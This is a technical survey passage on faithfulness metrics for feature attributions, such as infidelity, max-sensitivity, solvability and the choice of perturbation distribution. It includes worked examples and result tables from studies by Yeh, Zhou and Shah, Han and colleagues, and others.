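Unlike Pearson correlation over the same removals, rescaled infidelity ranks A above (0, 0, 1). But it is worse than correlation at detecting wrong signs, because the best multiplier can be negative. For example, (−1, −1, −2) has every sign wrong but gets the same score as A. Captum's code also allows a negative multiplier.

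Both versions remain in use under the same name. Captum does not rescale by default, and *FRInGe* defines infidelity without rescaling. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) includes the multiplier in the definition. Anyone comparing published infidelity scores has to check which version the researchers computed.

### The 2019 experiments

Yeh and colleagues compared explanations of image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They averaged each result over 50 images and used 1,000 perturbations per image. One of the methods, guided backpropagation, is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The table gives rescaled infidelities, where lower is better.

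| Method | MNIST, noisy baseline | MNIST, squares | CIFAR-10, squares | ImageNet, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.52 | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.88 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
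| KernelSHAP | – | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Least-infidelity attribution | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The attributions in the first column are slopes, and those in the other three are contributions. KernelSHAP has no ImageNet result because it produced only noise on images that large.

The attributions in the bottom row were bound to have the lowest infidelity because Yeh and colleagues fitted them to 20,000 draws from the same kind of perturbation that they used for the test. They describe the result as expected. When they switched to the Shapley weights, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity.

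The size of the gap is more informative. A multiplier of zero is always allowed, so rescaled infidelity cannot exceed E[change²]. On CIFAR-10, E[change²] must therefore be at least 16.03, and an infidelity of 2.27 means the best attribution accounts for at least 86% of the squared output change. A single list of scores can evidently predict this network's response to missing squares quite well, and the gradient-based methods predicted it much less accurately.

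Guided backpropagation did better than the other standard methods on ImageNet, but its faithfulness correlation was zero in Kavak and Wachinger's much later experiment. These results needn't conflict, because the ImageNet test removed squares, taking away parts of the objects that guided backpropagation outlines, while Kavak and Wachinger removed pixels scattered across the whole image.

Yeh and colleagues also checked whether the explanations depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the last layer of an ImageNet network with random values and measured the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. The correlation was low for all five methods, from 0.10 to 0.18. When they ignored the signs of the scores, it rose to about 0.6 for the four gradient-based methods but only to 0.28 for the attribution fitted to square patches.

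### The study of 16 people

To find out whether low infidelity helps people, Yeh and colleagues built a task with a known answer. Each picture had a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that relied only on the photograph and another that relied only on the caption. For the second model, they made the photograph unreliable by replacing it with a random one in 60% of the training pictures. They then showed 16 people a picture, a model's prediction and an explanation, and asked which half the model had used.

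| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Least-infidelity attribution | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the three standard methods did not help the participants. Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity broadly agrees with human performance. The evidence for this is thin, because each person saw each method only twice, once per model, which makes 32 answers per method. The percentages match 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers, so only one answer separates each of the three standard methods from the next.

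The 88% is a clear improvement, but the task favoured the least-infidelity attribution. That attribution was defined by two perturbations, removing the left half and removing the right half, and participants had to choose between those same halves. With two non-overlapping removals, zero infidelity is always possible, because the scores in each half only have to sum to the drop that its removal causes. The explanation in effect showed participants the answer to the question. This is a good argument for choosing perturbations to fit the question, provided the question is known in advance. The study can't show whether low infidelity helps people who don't know which parts of the input to compare.

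### Max-sensitivity and smoothing

In symbols, the stability measure that Yeh and colleagues paired with infidelity is:

max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y within distance r of x

Here φ(x) is the attribution at input x, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They estimated the maximum from 50 random points, each within 0.1 of the original in every pixel. They first scaled each attribution to length 1, so a result of 1 means the attribution changed by as much as its own length. Random search can miss the worst point, so the true maximum may be higher.

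An older measure, the local Lipschitz constant, divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the two inputs. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump between points arbitrarily close together, so this ratio can grow without bound. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attribution scores are finite.

An attribution can have low infidelity and still be unstable. On ImageNet, the attribution fitted to square patches had the lowest infidelity in the table but the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33 compared with 1.16 for the gradient. But Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much more than the model's output does around some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

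Smoothing replaces an explanation with its average over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad does this to the gradient, and the same step works for any method. Yeh and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a function of two numbers, a and b, whose slopes alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the slopes are (1, 0), which suggests that b has no effect, but raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Over a large area the slopes average about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

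They prove two theorems about smoothing. The first is that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation around x. The second concerns infidelity:

infidelity of smoothed φ at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of φ around x

C₁ measures how much the model's response to a perturbation varies between x and its neighbours, relative to the errors the neighbours' explanations make when applied at x. C₂ is the square of the average of these errors divided by the average of their squares. It is at most 1, and is small when errors of opposite sign cancel out.

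Yeh and colleagues state the second theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the bound's denominator is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4. Above 1/4 the bound is negative, which infidelity can't be. Replacing the denominator with (1 − √C₁)², which follows from the triangle inequality, fixes the theorem for any C₁ below 1. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, smoothing is certain to give a lower infidelity than the average around x when C₂ is below 0.64. Yeh and colleagues assume that this average is close to the infidelity at x.

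In the experiments, smoothing lowered both infidelity and max-sensitivity or left them unchanged to two decimal places. With the noisy baseline on MNIST, it cut the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23, but on CIFAR-10 it barely changed the infidelity of integrated gradients. Too much smoothing can also make infidelity worse. As Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing neighbourhood on MNIST, infidelity fell at first and then rose, while max-sensitivity kept falling.

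They also tried changing the model instead of the explanation. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small worst-case changes to its input, reduced the gradient's infidelity on MNIST from 2.42 to 0.36. This drop may have little to do with the explanations. The infidelities of integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and the least-infidelity attribution all fell by a similar factor, between seven and nine. This would happen if the retrained network's output changed less under perturbation, since E[change²] would shrink even if r stayed the same.

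### Later methods that optimise the metric

Computing the least-infidelity attribution for a large image requires estimating a score for every pixel from random perturbations. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) instead look for the weighted average of several existing methods' attributions that has the lowest infidelity, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. With seven methods, they only have to find seven weights for each image, and 50 perturbations were enough in their experiments.

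Averaging helps because, by their main theorem, the infidelity of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the separate infidelities minus a term that measures how much the methods' predictions differ. On the three-feature model, A and B have infidelities of 2/7 and 1/7, but an equal mixture has an infidelity of 0.107, lower than either. The best mixture is one third A and two thirds B, which gives (0.667, 0.667, 2) and an infidelity of 0.095, nearly as good as the unrestricted optimum of 0.089. It keeps the correct score for feature 3, which A and B share.

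Decker and colleagues tested the weights on 200 new perturbations per image, using ImageNet photographs and five networks. Each perturbation replaced random pixels with blurred ones. The infidelity of the mixture was 7% to 13% below that of the best single method, and its faithfulness correlation was also higher on every network. The advantage persisted when they replaced pixels with zeros or with the image's average colour. However, they restrict scores to between 0 and 1, so the combined attribution can't represent evidence against a class.

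The advantage didn't carry over fully to ranked deletion. In a test on one network that removed the top-ranked 10% of pixels, the mixture with the lowest infidelity caused a smaller drop in confidence than guided backpropagation alone. The mixture that Decker and colleagues optimised purely for stability caused the largest drop. They recommend minimising infidelity and instability together.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to produce explanations. The network first learns from the outputs of existing methods, excluding any that score badly on any of ten faithfulness metrics. It then learns to maximise the correlation between attribution sums and output changes over random sets of features. Once trained, it explains an ImageNet prediction in about 3 milliseconds, compared with 95 for integrated gradients on the same classifier.

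Guo and colleagues call one of their ten metrics infidelity but redefine it as a correlation, so higher is better. Their explainer had the best or joint-best average rank on all 12 tasks, though a good rank didn't always mean good predictions. Its "infidelity" correlation was only 0.014 on ImageNet with the classifier DeiT, compared with 0.238 on a small table of health data.

Guo and colleagues also give a proof that one attribution can be optimal on all ten metrics, but the proof assumes that some attribution has the highest possible correlation for every collection of feature sets at once. The three-feature model has no such attribution under Pearson correlation. Feature 2 must score zero for a perfect correlation over {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, but above zero for a perfect correlation over {2}, {3} and {2, 3}.

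In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) optimise a ranking instead. They train explanations to do well on ranked deletion and on its counterpart, insertion, which adds features in order of importance.

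## Who chooses the perturbations: critics and defenders

Infidelity can't be computed until someone chooses the perturbation distribution μ, and that choice can decide which attribution scores better. For the model f(x) = x₁·x₂ + 2·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), attribution A is (1, 1, 2) and attribution B is (0.5, 0.5, 2). Each feature is 1 away from its baseline of 0, so the numbers are the same whether they stand for slopes or contributions.

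| Perturbation | Infidelity of A | Infidelity of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 on each feature | 0.0016 | 0.0216 | A |
| Remove one feature | 0 | 0.167 | A |
| Remove two features | 0.333 | 0.167 | B |
| Remove all three | 1 | 0 | B |

Under noise, the output falls by I₁ + I₂ − I₁I₂ + 2I₃. A predicts I₁ + I₂ + 2I₃, so its only error is the product I₁I₂, which has a mean square of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. B also misses half of I₁ and half of I₂, which adds 0.02 to the mean squared error. B does better in the last row because only B is complete.

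Only μ, the distribution of perturbations, changes from row to row. Critics conclude that infidelity is just a regression error on inputs the evaluator picked. Defenders answer that every prediction applies to some set of cases, and that μ specifies which. A more recent view is that the choice of μ needs a justification from outside the metric, based on how people will use the explanation.

### Metrics that anyone can optimise

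Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, say that an explanation "solves" a metric if no other explanation of the same output scores higher. Most faithfulness metrics need only the model, the input and the explanation, so the designer of an explanation method, who has all three, can search directly for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts such a metric would use any other explanation.

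Some metrics don't need a search. Occlusion always has a perfect rank correlation with the drops from removing single words. Zhou and Shah also prove that occlusion is the best way to find one word whose removal flips the model's decision. This holds for two classes, as in their experiments, but can fail with three or more, because the word whose removal most lowers the predicted class's score may not be the one whose removal lifts a rival class above it.

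For infidelity, the solution is the least-squares regression φ*, and the critics' point becomes exact:

infidelity(φ) = infidelity(φ*) + E[(I·φ − I·φ*)²]

The first term is the smallest error any list of scores can achieve, so it is the same for every method. The second is the mean squared difference between the method's forecasts and the regression's. When all seven removals of the three-feature model are equally likely, the first term is 5/56, and the second is 11/56 for A and 3/56 for B. Ranking methods by infidelity is therefore the same as ranking them by how closely their forecasts match the regression's.

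Zhou and Shah call the general version of this a duality between definitions and evaluations. Any metric defines an explanation, the one that scores best on it, and any explanation method defines a metric, such as closeness to that method's own scores. Shapley values would rank first on a metric of closeness to Shapley values, but few people would accept that as evidence for them.

Optimising a metric raises the worry of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Zhou and Shah tested this on a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They optimised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every number of words from none to all. The average sentence has 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, so they used beam search. It builds rankings from the most important word down and keeps only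 the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

| Method | Target score (higher is better) | Words removed before the decision flips (lower is better) | Rank correlation with single-word drops (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 0.369 |
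| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random scores | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Beam search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. It also did best on the share of words removed before the prediction flipped, which it had not optimised, so its advantage was not limited to one formula. But that measure is also based on deleting words in ranked order. In the last column, the only one that compares scores with separately measured output changes, beam search did worse than both LIME and occlusion.

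Zhou and Shah also ran a test that nobody can solve in advance. They gave training sentences random labels, then inserted text that revealed the label, so an accurate model had to rely on the insertion. When they inserted whole sentences into one class only, 92% of the words that beam search ranked highest were inserted, compared with 84% for LIME. When they inserted sentences into both classes, the figures were 67% for beam search and 72% for LIME. This test resembles ordinary tests of prediction, where the evaluator holds labels that the model can't see. Infidelity has no such hidden answer because anyone can draw more perturbations from μ, although fresh draws can expose an attribution that overfits a small sample.

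A solvable metric can still be right, but a high score on it is weak evidence for a method whose designer could have optimised the metric directly. The question then is whether the metric's solution is the explanation people want. Zhou and Shah would rather judge explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning a measurable benefit in a task such as finding spurious correlations or auditing a model for fairness. They concede that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with such tasks at all.

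### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that for most models no attribution does well under every μ. They first show that eight common methods, including LIME, occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient, fit a simple model g to the original model f around the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the distribution of perturbed inputs) and their loss (the measure of error). Occlusion, for instance, fits changes in output, while integrated gradients shrinks the whole input by a random factor and fits the slopes there. Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't fit the scheme.

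The theorem uses the distance between f and the class G of simple models, usually linear ones:

d(f, G) = the smallest value, over all g in G, of the largest loss over all inputs

It states that however well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(f, G). The proof is short:

1. Take the explanation g* and find the input where its loss is largest, anywhere in the input space.
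2. Define a new neighbourhood as the straight line from the original input to that worst input.
3. The largest loss on this line is the loss at the worst input. It can't be below d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the largest loss of the best possible g, and g* is at most as good.

Suppose the inputs to the three-feature model range from the baseline to (1, 1, 1) and the loss is the squared error of the predicted drop. The attribution with the smallest worst-case error is then (2/3, 2/3, 2), whose predictions are never off by more than 1/3, so the distance is 1/9. A is exact for single removals, but by the theorem, its squared error reaches at least 1/9 in some neighbourhood. For example, removing features 1 and 2 together gives a squared error of 1.

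The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error, whereas infidelity is an average. Along the line from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1), A's squared error reaches 1 but averages only 0.2. The proof also doesn't require the bad neighbourhood to be close to the input, or to contain only perturbations that users care about. An attribution could therefore fail in the theorem's sense and still predict every change its user will ask about. If f belongs to G, the distance is zero and one explanation can be perfect everywhere.

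Han and colleagues support the theorem with an experiment on two datasets, one on life expectancy and one on home-equity loans. They either set the features that each method ranked lowest to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. If a method ranks features well, these changes should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and its smoothed version, SmoothGrad, did best when noise was added. Han and colleagues conclude that the type of perturbation "directly determines explanation method performance".

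The experiment is good evidence for that conclusion but not for the theorem. One winning group of methods computes contributions and the other computes slopes, and the two can rank features in opposite orders even when both are correct. Han and colleagues report consistent results for all their models, including a linear regression, which the theorem exempts. For that model, at least, the reversal came from the difference between slopes and contributions.

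They also propose choosing between methods by checking that the explanation recovers the model exactly when the model is linear. On continuous data, the gradient passes because it returns the model's weights, while integrated gradients and occlusion fail because they return the weights times the input. This rule favours slopes by definition, since the weights times the input are an equally correct account of a linear model's contributions.

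Han and colleagues' warning about on-or-off perturbations is more useful. Take the model sin(πx) at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The output is 0 at both points, so removing the feature changes nothing, even though the output rises to 1 halfway between them. Under a removal test, a score of zero for the feature would count as perfect. Even after applying their rule, Han and colleagues leave the final choice of neighbourhood to the context.

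### The defenders' reply

Defenders of predictive tests can accept both arguments. An economic forecast is for a particular country and year, and nobody faults it for failing elsewhere. Similarly, A predicts the effect of small independent noise with a typical error of 0.04, and B predicts the effect of removing everything with no error. These results seem to conflict only when someone omits μ and reports "infidelity" as a property of the attribution alone.

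Yeh and colleagues included μ in the definition for this purpose. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, call the choice of distribution crucial because, with the right one, infidelity can evaluate either local or baseline-oriented methods. They add Gaussian noise to test local methods. In their experiments on linear models of loan data and skin-lesion images, a ranked-deletion test, whose perturbations don't match local attributions, rated the gradient about as low as random scores, even though the gradient describes a linear model's slopes exactly.

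Solvability also looks less damaging on this view. If the regression gives the best forecasts, people who want forecasts should run it, and the metric measures how much accuracy they lose by using a method that takes less compute. The error that remains at the optimum also shows how much of the model's response to μ any single list of scores can capture.

But researchers who state μ can still choose one that suits their own method. *FRInGe* set its parameters using a combined score that included infidelity, on some of the images it then reported results for. The paper discloses this and advises reading the results as benchmark comparisons, not as a held-out test. Gajewski and colleagues started from published settings for their metrics, then adjusted them "to ensure an appropriate distribution of scores". With such disclosures, readers can repeat the test with another μ, but they still have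 to judge which μ matters for their own purposes.

### Letting the use decide

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to settle that question. In their framework, an evaluator chooses the comparisons, the assessment and the method of combining. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form, including these six:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
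| Infidelity | Draws from μ | Squared gap between forecast and change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features at baseline | The drop, paired with the sum of scores | Pearson correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Drop in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | Drop in output, with a minus sign | Mean |
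| PGI | Noise on the top-ranked features | Size of the change | Mean |
| PGU | Noise on all the other features | Size of the change, with a minus sign | Mean |

The first two metrics assess the attribution's scores as a forecast, while the other four use the attribution to choose which features to perturb in their comparisons.

A proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the others uses a model with four features. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these single removals, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attribution scores.

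| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one metric, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three in opposite orders. The model isn't strange, since switching a feature on never lowers its output. The proof shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are. The reversal between A and B is narrower but in one way more troubling for users of infidelity, because the assessment and the method of combining stay fixed in that case.

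Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why metrics might disagree: people might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, make one shared concept precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second. All eight metrics compare what an explanation implies about the model with the model's actual outputs, but they use different accounts of what the explanation implies. If they are right, larger samples and better estimators won't remove the disagreement. However, their framework partly guarantees this conclusion, since it admits only metrics that test an explanation against the model's outputs. It excludes the rival concept that a faithful explanation must trace the network's internal computation.

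Their case study is the Wells Fargo procedure, which uses Shapley values to choose the reasons given in a loan-refusal notice, with an approved reference profile as the baseline. The official interpretation of the United States rules requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The notice is also meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short.

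These purposes help in choosing the baseline. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused instead of approving, so the reference should be someone who was approved. One of the regulator's example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, but its worked example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

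The purposes don't determine how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |
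| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons, chosen by Shapley value, lists late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Single-factor effects can also mislead. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, then correcting one changes nothing, so neither factor is assigned any of the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues ask the lender to justify dividing joint effects between factors, given that the notice is supposed to help applicants find errors and improve, but they don't offer a replacement rule.

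In this case, even detailed regulations and a documented purpose only narrowed the choice of baseline and left open how to treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two choices, assessment and combination, for future work. A researcher who compares attribution methods on ImageNet photographs has far less context to work with, because the explanations have no particular audience.

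### The choices in practice

Published tests differ in at least seven choices, and each choice changes what a good score means.

| Choice | Common options | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Noise scale | Small or large σ | Accurate forecasts for changes of that size |
| Subset size | One feature, a fixed number, or a range | Accurate forecasts for removing that many features |
| Baseline | Zero, average, blur, random values | Accurate forecasts for a switch to that substitute |
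| Grouping | Scattered pixels or square patches | Accurate totals for pixels or for regions |
| Text removal | Deleting words, masking them, zeroing their embeddings | Accurate forecasts for that kind of gap |
| Sampling | Independent or conditional | Accurate forecasts for unrestricted changes, or for changes that follow the data |
| Output | Logit or probability | Accurate forecasts on that scale |

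**Noise scale.** Iselborn and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on standardised data, and *FRInGe* uses 0.02. On the three-feature model, reducing the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers A's infidelity from 0.0016 to 0.00000016 and B's from 0.0216 to 0.0002. A still scores better, but B's infidelity goes from about 14 times A's to about 1,250 times. Infidelities measured at different noise scales therefore aren't comparable.

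In the table at the start of this section, A does better when μ removes one feature, and B does better when it removes two or three. Choosing how many features a benchmark removes therefore partly determines how much interactions between features affect the scores.

**Baseline.** When Gajewski and colleagues switched the baseline from random values to black, their ranking of methods nearly reversed. *FRInGe* reports a related effect in ranked deletion, using a test that removes pixels by blurring them. The strongest competitor was BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that follows a path of increasing blur. The paper suggests that this match plausibly explains BlurIG's lead over the other competitors.

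Perturbing a patch of pixels tests only the sum of their attribution scores. Suppose μ removes either features 1 and 2 together or feature 3 alone. B then has an infidelity of 0, but so does (−4, 5, 2), because its first two scores have the same sum as B's. Overlapping patches at random positions leave less room to shift scores between pixels, since each pixel then shares patches with different neighbours.

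**Text removal.** Words have no natural zero value to replace them with. Zhou and Shah delete them, which shortens the sentence. The alternatives they list are a special token for an unknown or masked word, an embedding of all zeros, or a replacement word from another language model. Deletion can break the grammar, while a fluent replacement can introduce a new meaning, so the model may respond to the substitute as much as to the loss of the original word.

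Independent sampling changes each feature without regard to the others, while conditional sampling preserves the relationships between features in the data. Gajewski and colleagues perturb features independently for efficiency, though their method allows either. Suppose features 1 and 2 of the three-feature model always have equal values in the data. Conditional noise with σ = 0.2 then moves them together, and A and (2, 0, 2) both have an infidelity of 0.0048. Independent noise separates them, giving 0.0016 for A and 0.0816 for (2, 0, 2). When two features always vary together, only independent sampling can show which one the model uses, but it does so by running the model on combinations that never occur in the data.

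**Output.** Iselborn and colleagues compute attributions from logits, a classifier's raw scores, but evaluate them on probabilities, which they describe as common practice. *FRInGe* measures infidelity on the logit. In a two-class model with one logit, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, so it is at most a quarter as steep. For small perturbations, a perfect logit gradient therefore overestimates the change in probability by a factor of at least four, unless the evaluator rescales the attributions. Captum leaves this rescaling off by default, which users may not notice.

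### When the attribution picks the perturbations

Some tests add random noise but let the attribution decide where it goes. OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, includes two of them, which Shanklin and colleagues set out in full. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds Gaussian noise to the k features with the highest scores and measures the average size of the change in predicted probability:

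PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x with noise on the top k features)|

A higher PGI is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds noise to all the other features instead, and a lower value is better. The benchmark computes both for a range of k and reports the area under the curve.

Both tests use only the order of the scores, so neither is a forecasting test, despite the random noise. On the three-feature model, A and B rank the features identically, so they get identical results at every k under the same tie-breaking rule. The attribution (−5, −5, −4) has every sign wrong, but it also gets these results if the evaluator ranks scores by signed value.

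Iselborn and colleagues' metric, the directed prediction change, replaces features in ranked order and multiplies each change in output by the signs of the score and the perturbation. It therefore tests whether a score correctly predicts the direction of the change in output, but not its size.

Soft token masking, which Zhao and Shan proposed for language models in 2024, uses the scores' sizes in a different way. It treats each word's score, a number from 0 to 1, as the probability of keeping that word. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding nine times out of ten, and otherwise the test sets the embedding to zero. The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

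soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. D_keep is the distance when the test keeps words with probability equal to their scores, and D_remove is the distance when it removes them with that probability. Higher values are better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design rewards high scores even when they don't identify the important words. The average score equals the expected share of words kept, so a method that gives every word 0.9 leaves the text almost intact and gets a good soft sufficiency. They showed this on film reviews with the language model Llama. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the model's attention weights.

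| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most words. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that the new scores average to a target share π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of the words on average, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, keep 60%. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

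After the correction, random scores had the lowest soft sufficiency on the film reviews for both language models tested, Llama and Mistral. The correction helped much less with soft comprehensiveness. On short review sentences, random scores beat seven of the eight attribution methods with one model and all eight with the other. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about a half. They can't say whether the rankings are wrong or the models need that much context.

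The correction raises scores to a power, which preserves their order but not their size, so the test no longer measures whether a method's original scores had the right scale. A forecasting test avoids the original bias more simply by drawing the same perturbations for every method.

Evaluators of language models also have to choose whether to let attention change when they mask a word. A transformer uses the words themselves to compute how much attention each one gets, so masking one word also shifts attention among the rest. Huang and Chan let the attention adjust in their main results, but they also ran a version that freezes it at its values for the original text. The main version measures the model's full response to a missing word, while the frozen version isolates what the word contributed through the original attention pattern.

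## How much linearity the tests assume

Every forecasting test predicts an output change by adding up attribution scores. If the features' effects on the model's output don't add up in the same way, no attribution can predict all the changes.

A perfect forecast requires the effects of removals to be additive when a test removes sets of features, and the output to be linear in the noise when a test adds noise. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

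### Removal effects that add up

Removal effects are additive if removing any set of features lowers the output by the sum of the drops from removing its members one at a time:

Δ(S) = sum of Δ({i}) over all i in S

For a given input and baseline, some attribution satisfies sensitivity-n for every n exactly when this equation holds for every set S. The proof is short:

1. At n = 1, the property requires each score φᵢ to equal Δ({i}), so the only candidate is occlusion.
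2. For any larger set, the property requires Δ(S) to equal the sum of the scores, which is now the sum of the single drops. The removal effects must therefore be additive.
3. If they are additive, occlusion's scores give the right sum for every set.

The condition covers only those inputs that mix original values with baseline values. It leaves the output everywhere else free, so the model need not be linear. An example is

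h(x) = x₁² + 2·x₂

at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 1, removing feature 2 lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3. The attribution (1, 2) is right every time. Any other sum of one-feature functions would pass too, however sharply each one curves.

Ancona and colleagues state a stricter condition in their Proposition 4. The five methods they compare all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. This is stricter because all five methods must satisfy sensitivity-n, including gradient times input. The slopes of h at (1, 1) are both 2, so gradient times input predicts a drop of 2 when feature 1 is removed, but the true drop is 1. Occlusion and integrated gradients both give attributions of (1, 2).

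Their proof does not make this distinction. It assumes that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, but h has no such pair. The proposition does hold for smooth models. If gradient times input predicts single removals exactly at every input, the output must change in proportion to each feature, and additivity then makes the whole model linear. ReLU networks can violate the proposition because they can compute |x₁| + |x₂|, which has kinks only where a feature equals its baseline of zero. All five methods predict the effect of every removal exactly for this function. It is linear along the straight line from the baseline to any one input, which may be all that "behaves linearly" was meant to require.

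Additivity can also depend on the output scale. Suppose a classifier's logit is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (1, 1). Removing either feature lowers the logit by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. On the probability scale, removing either feature lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.88, but removing both lowers it to 0.50, a drop of 0.48 rather than the 0.20 obtained by adding the two separate drops.

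The way the tester fills in missing features can also break additivity. *Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, considers the linear model x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), where each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The paper replaces a missing feature with its expected value given the other one. If the features have a correlation of 0.5, removing feature 1 lowers the output by 0.5, removing feature 2 lowers it by 1.5, and removing both lowers it by 4. If these three removals are equally likely, every attribution has an infidelity of at least 0.444, even though the model is exactly linear. Replacing each missing feature with its overall mean restores additivity.

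### Linearity under noise

An attribution has zero infidelity under noise only if f(x) − f(x − I) equals I·φ for essentially every draw I. Gaussian noise can reach any point, however small its standard deviation, so a continuous model can meet this condition only if it is linear everywhere.

No set of slopes can predict the change in h exactly, because subtracting I₁ from the first feature lowers x₁² by 2I₁ − I₁², which contains a squared term. The best slopes are those of the gradient, (2, 2), and their infidelity is 3σ⁴.

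Noise with a limited range allows the reverse case. An example is min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with noise of at most 1 in either direction on each feature. The first feature never exceeds the second, so the output falls by exactly I₁, and the slopes (1, 0) predict this change exactly. With a baseline of zero, however, removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1.

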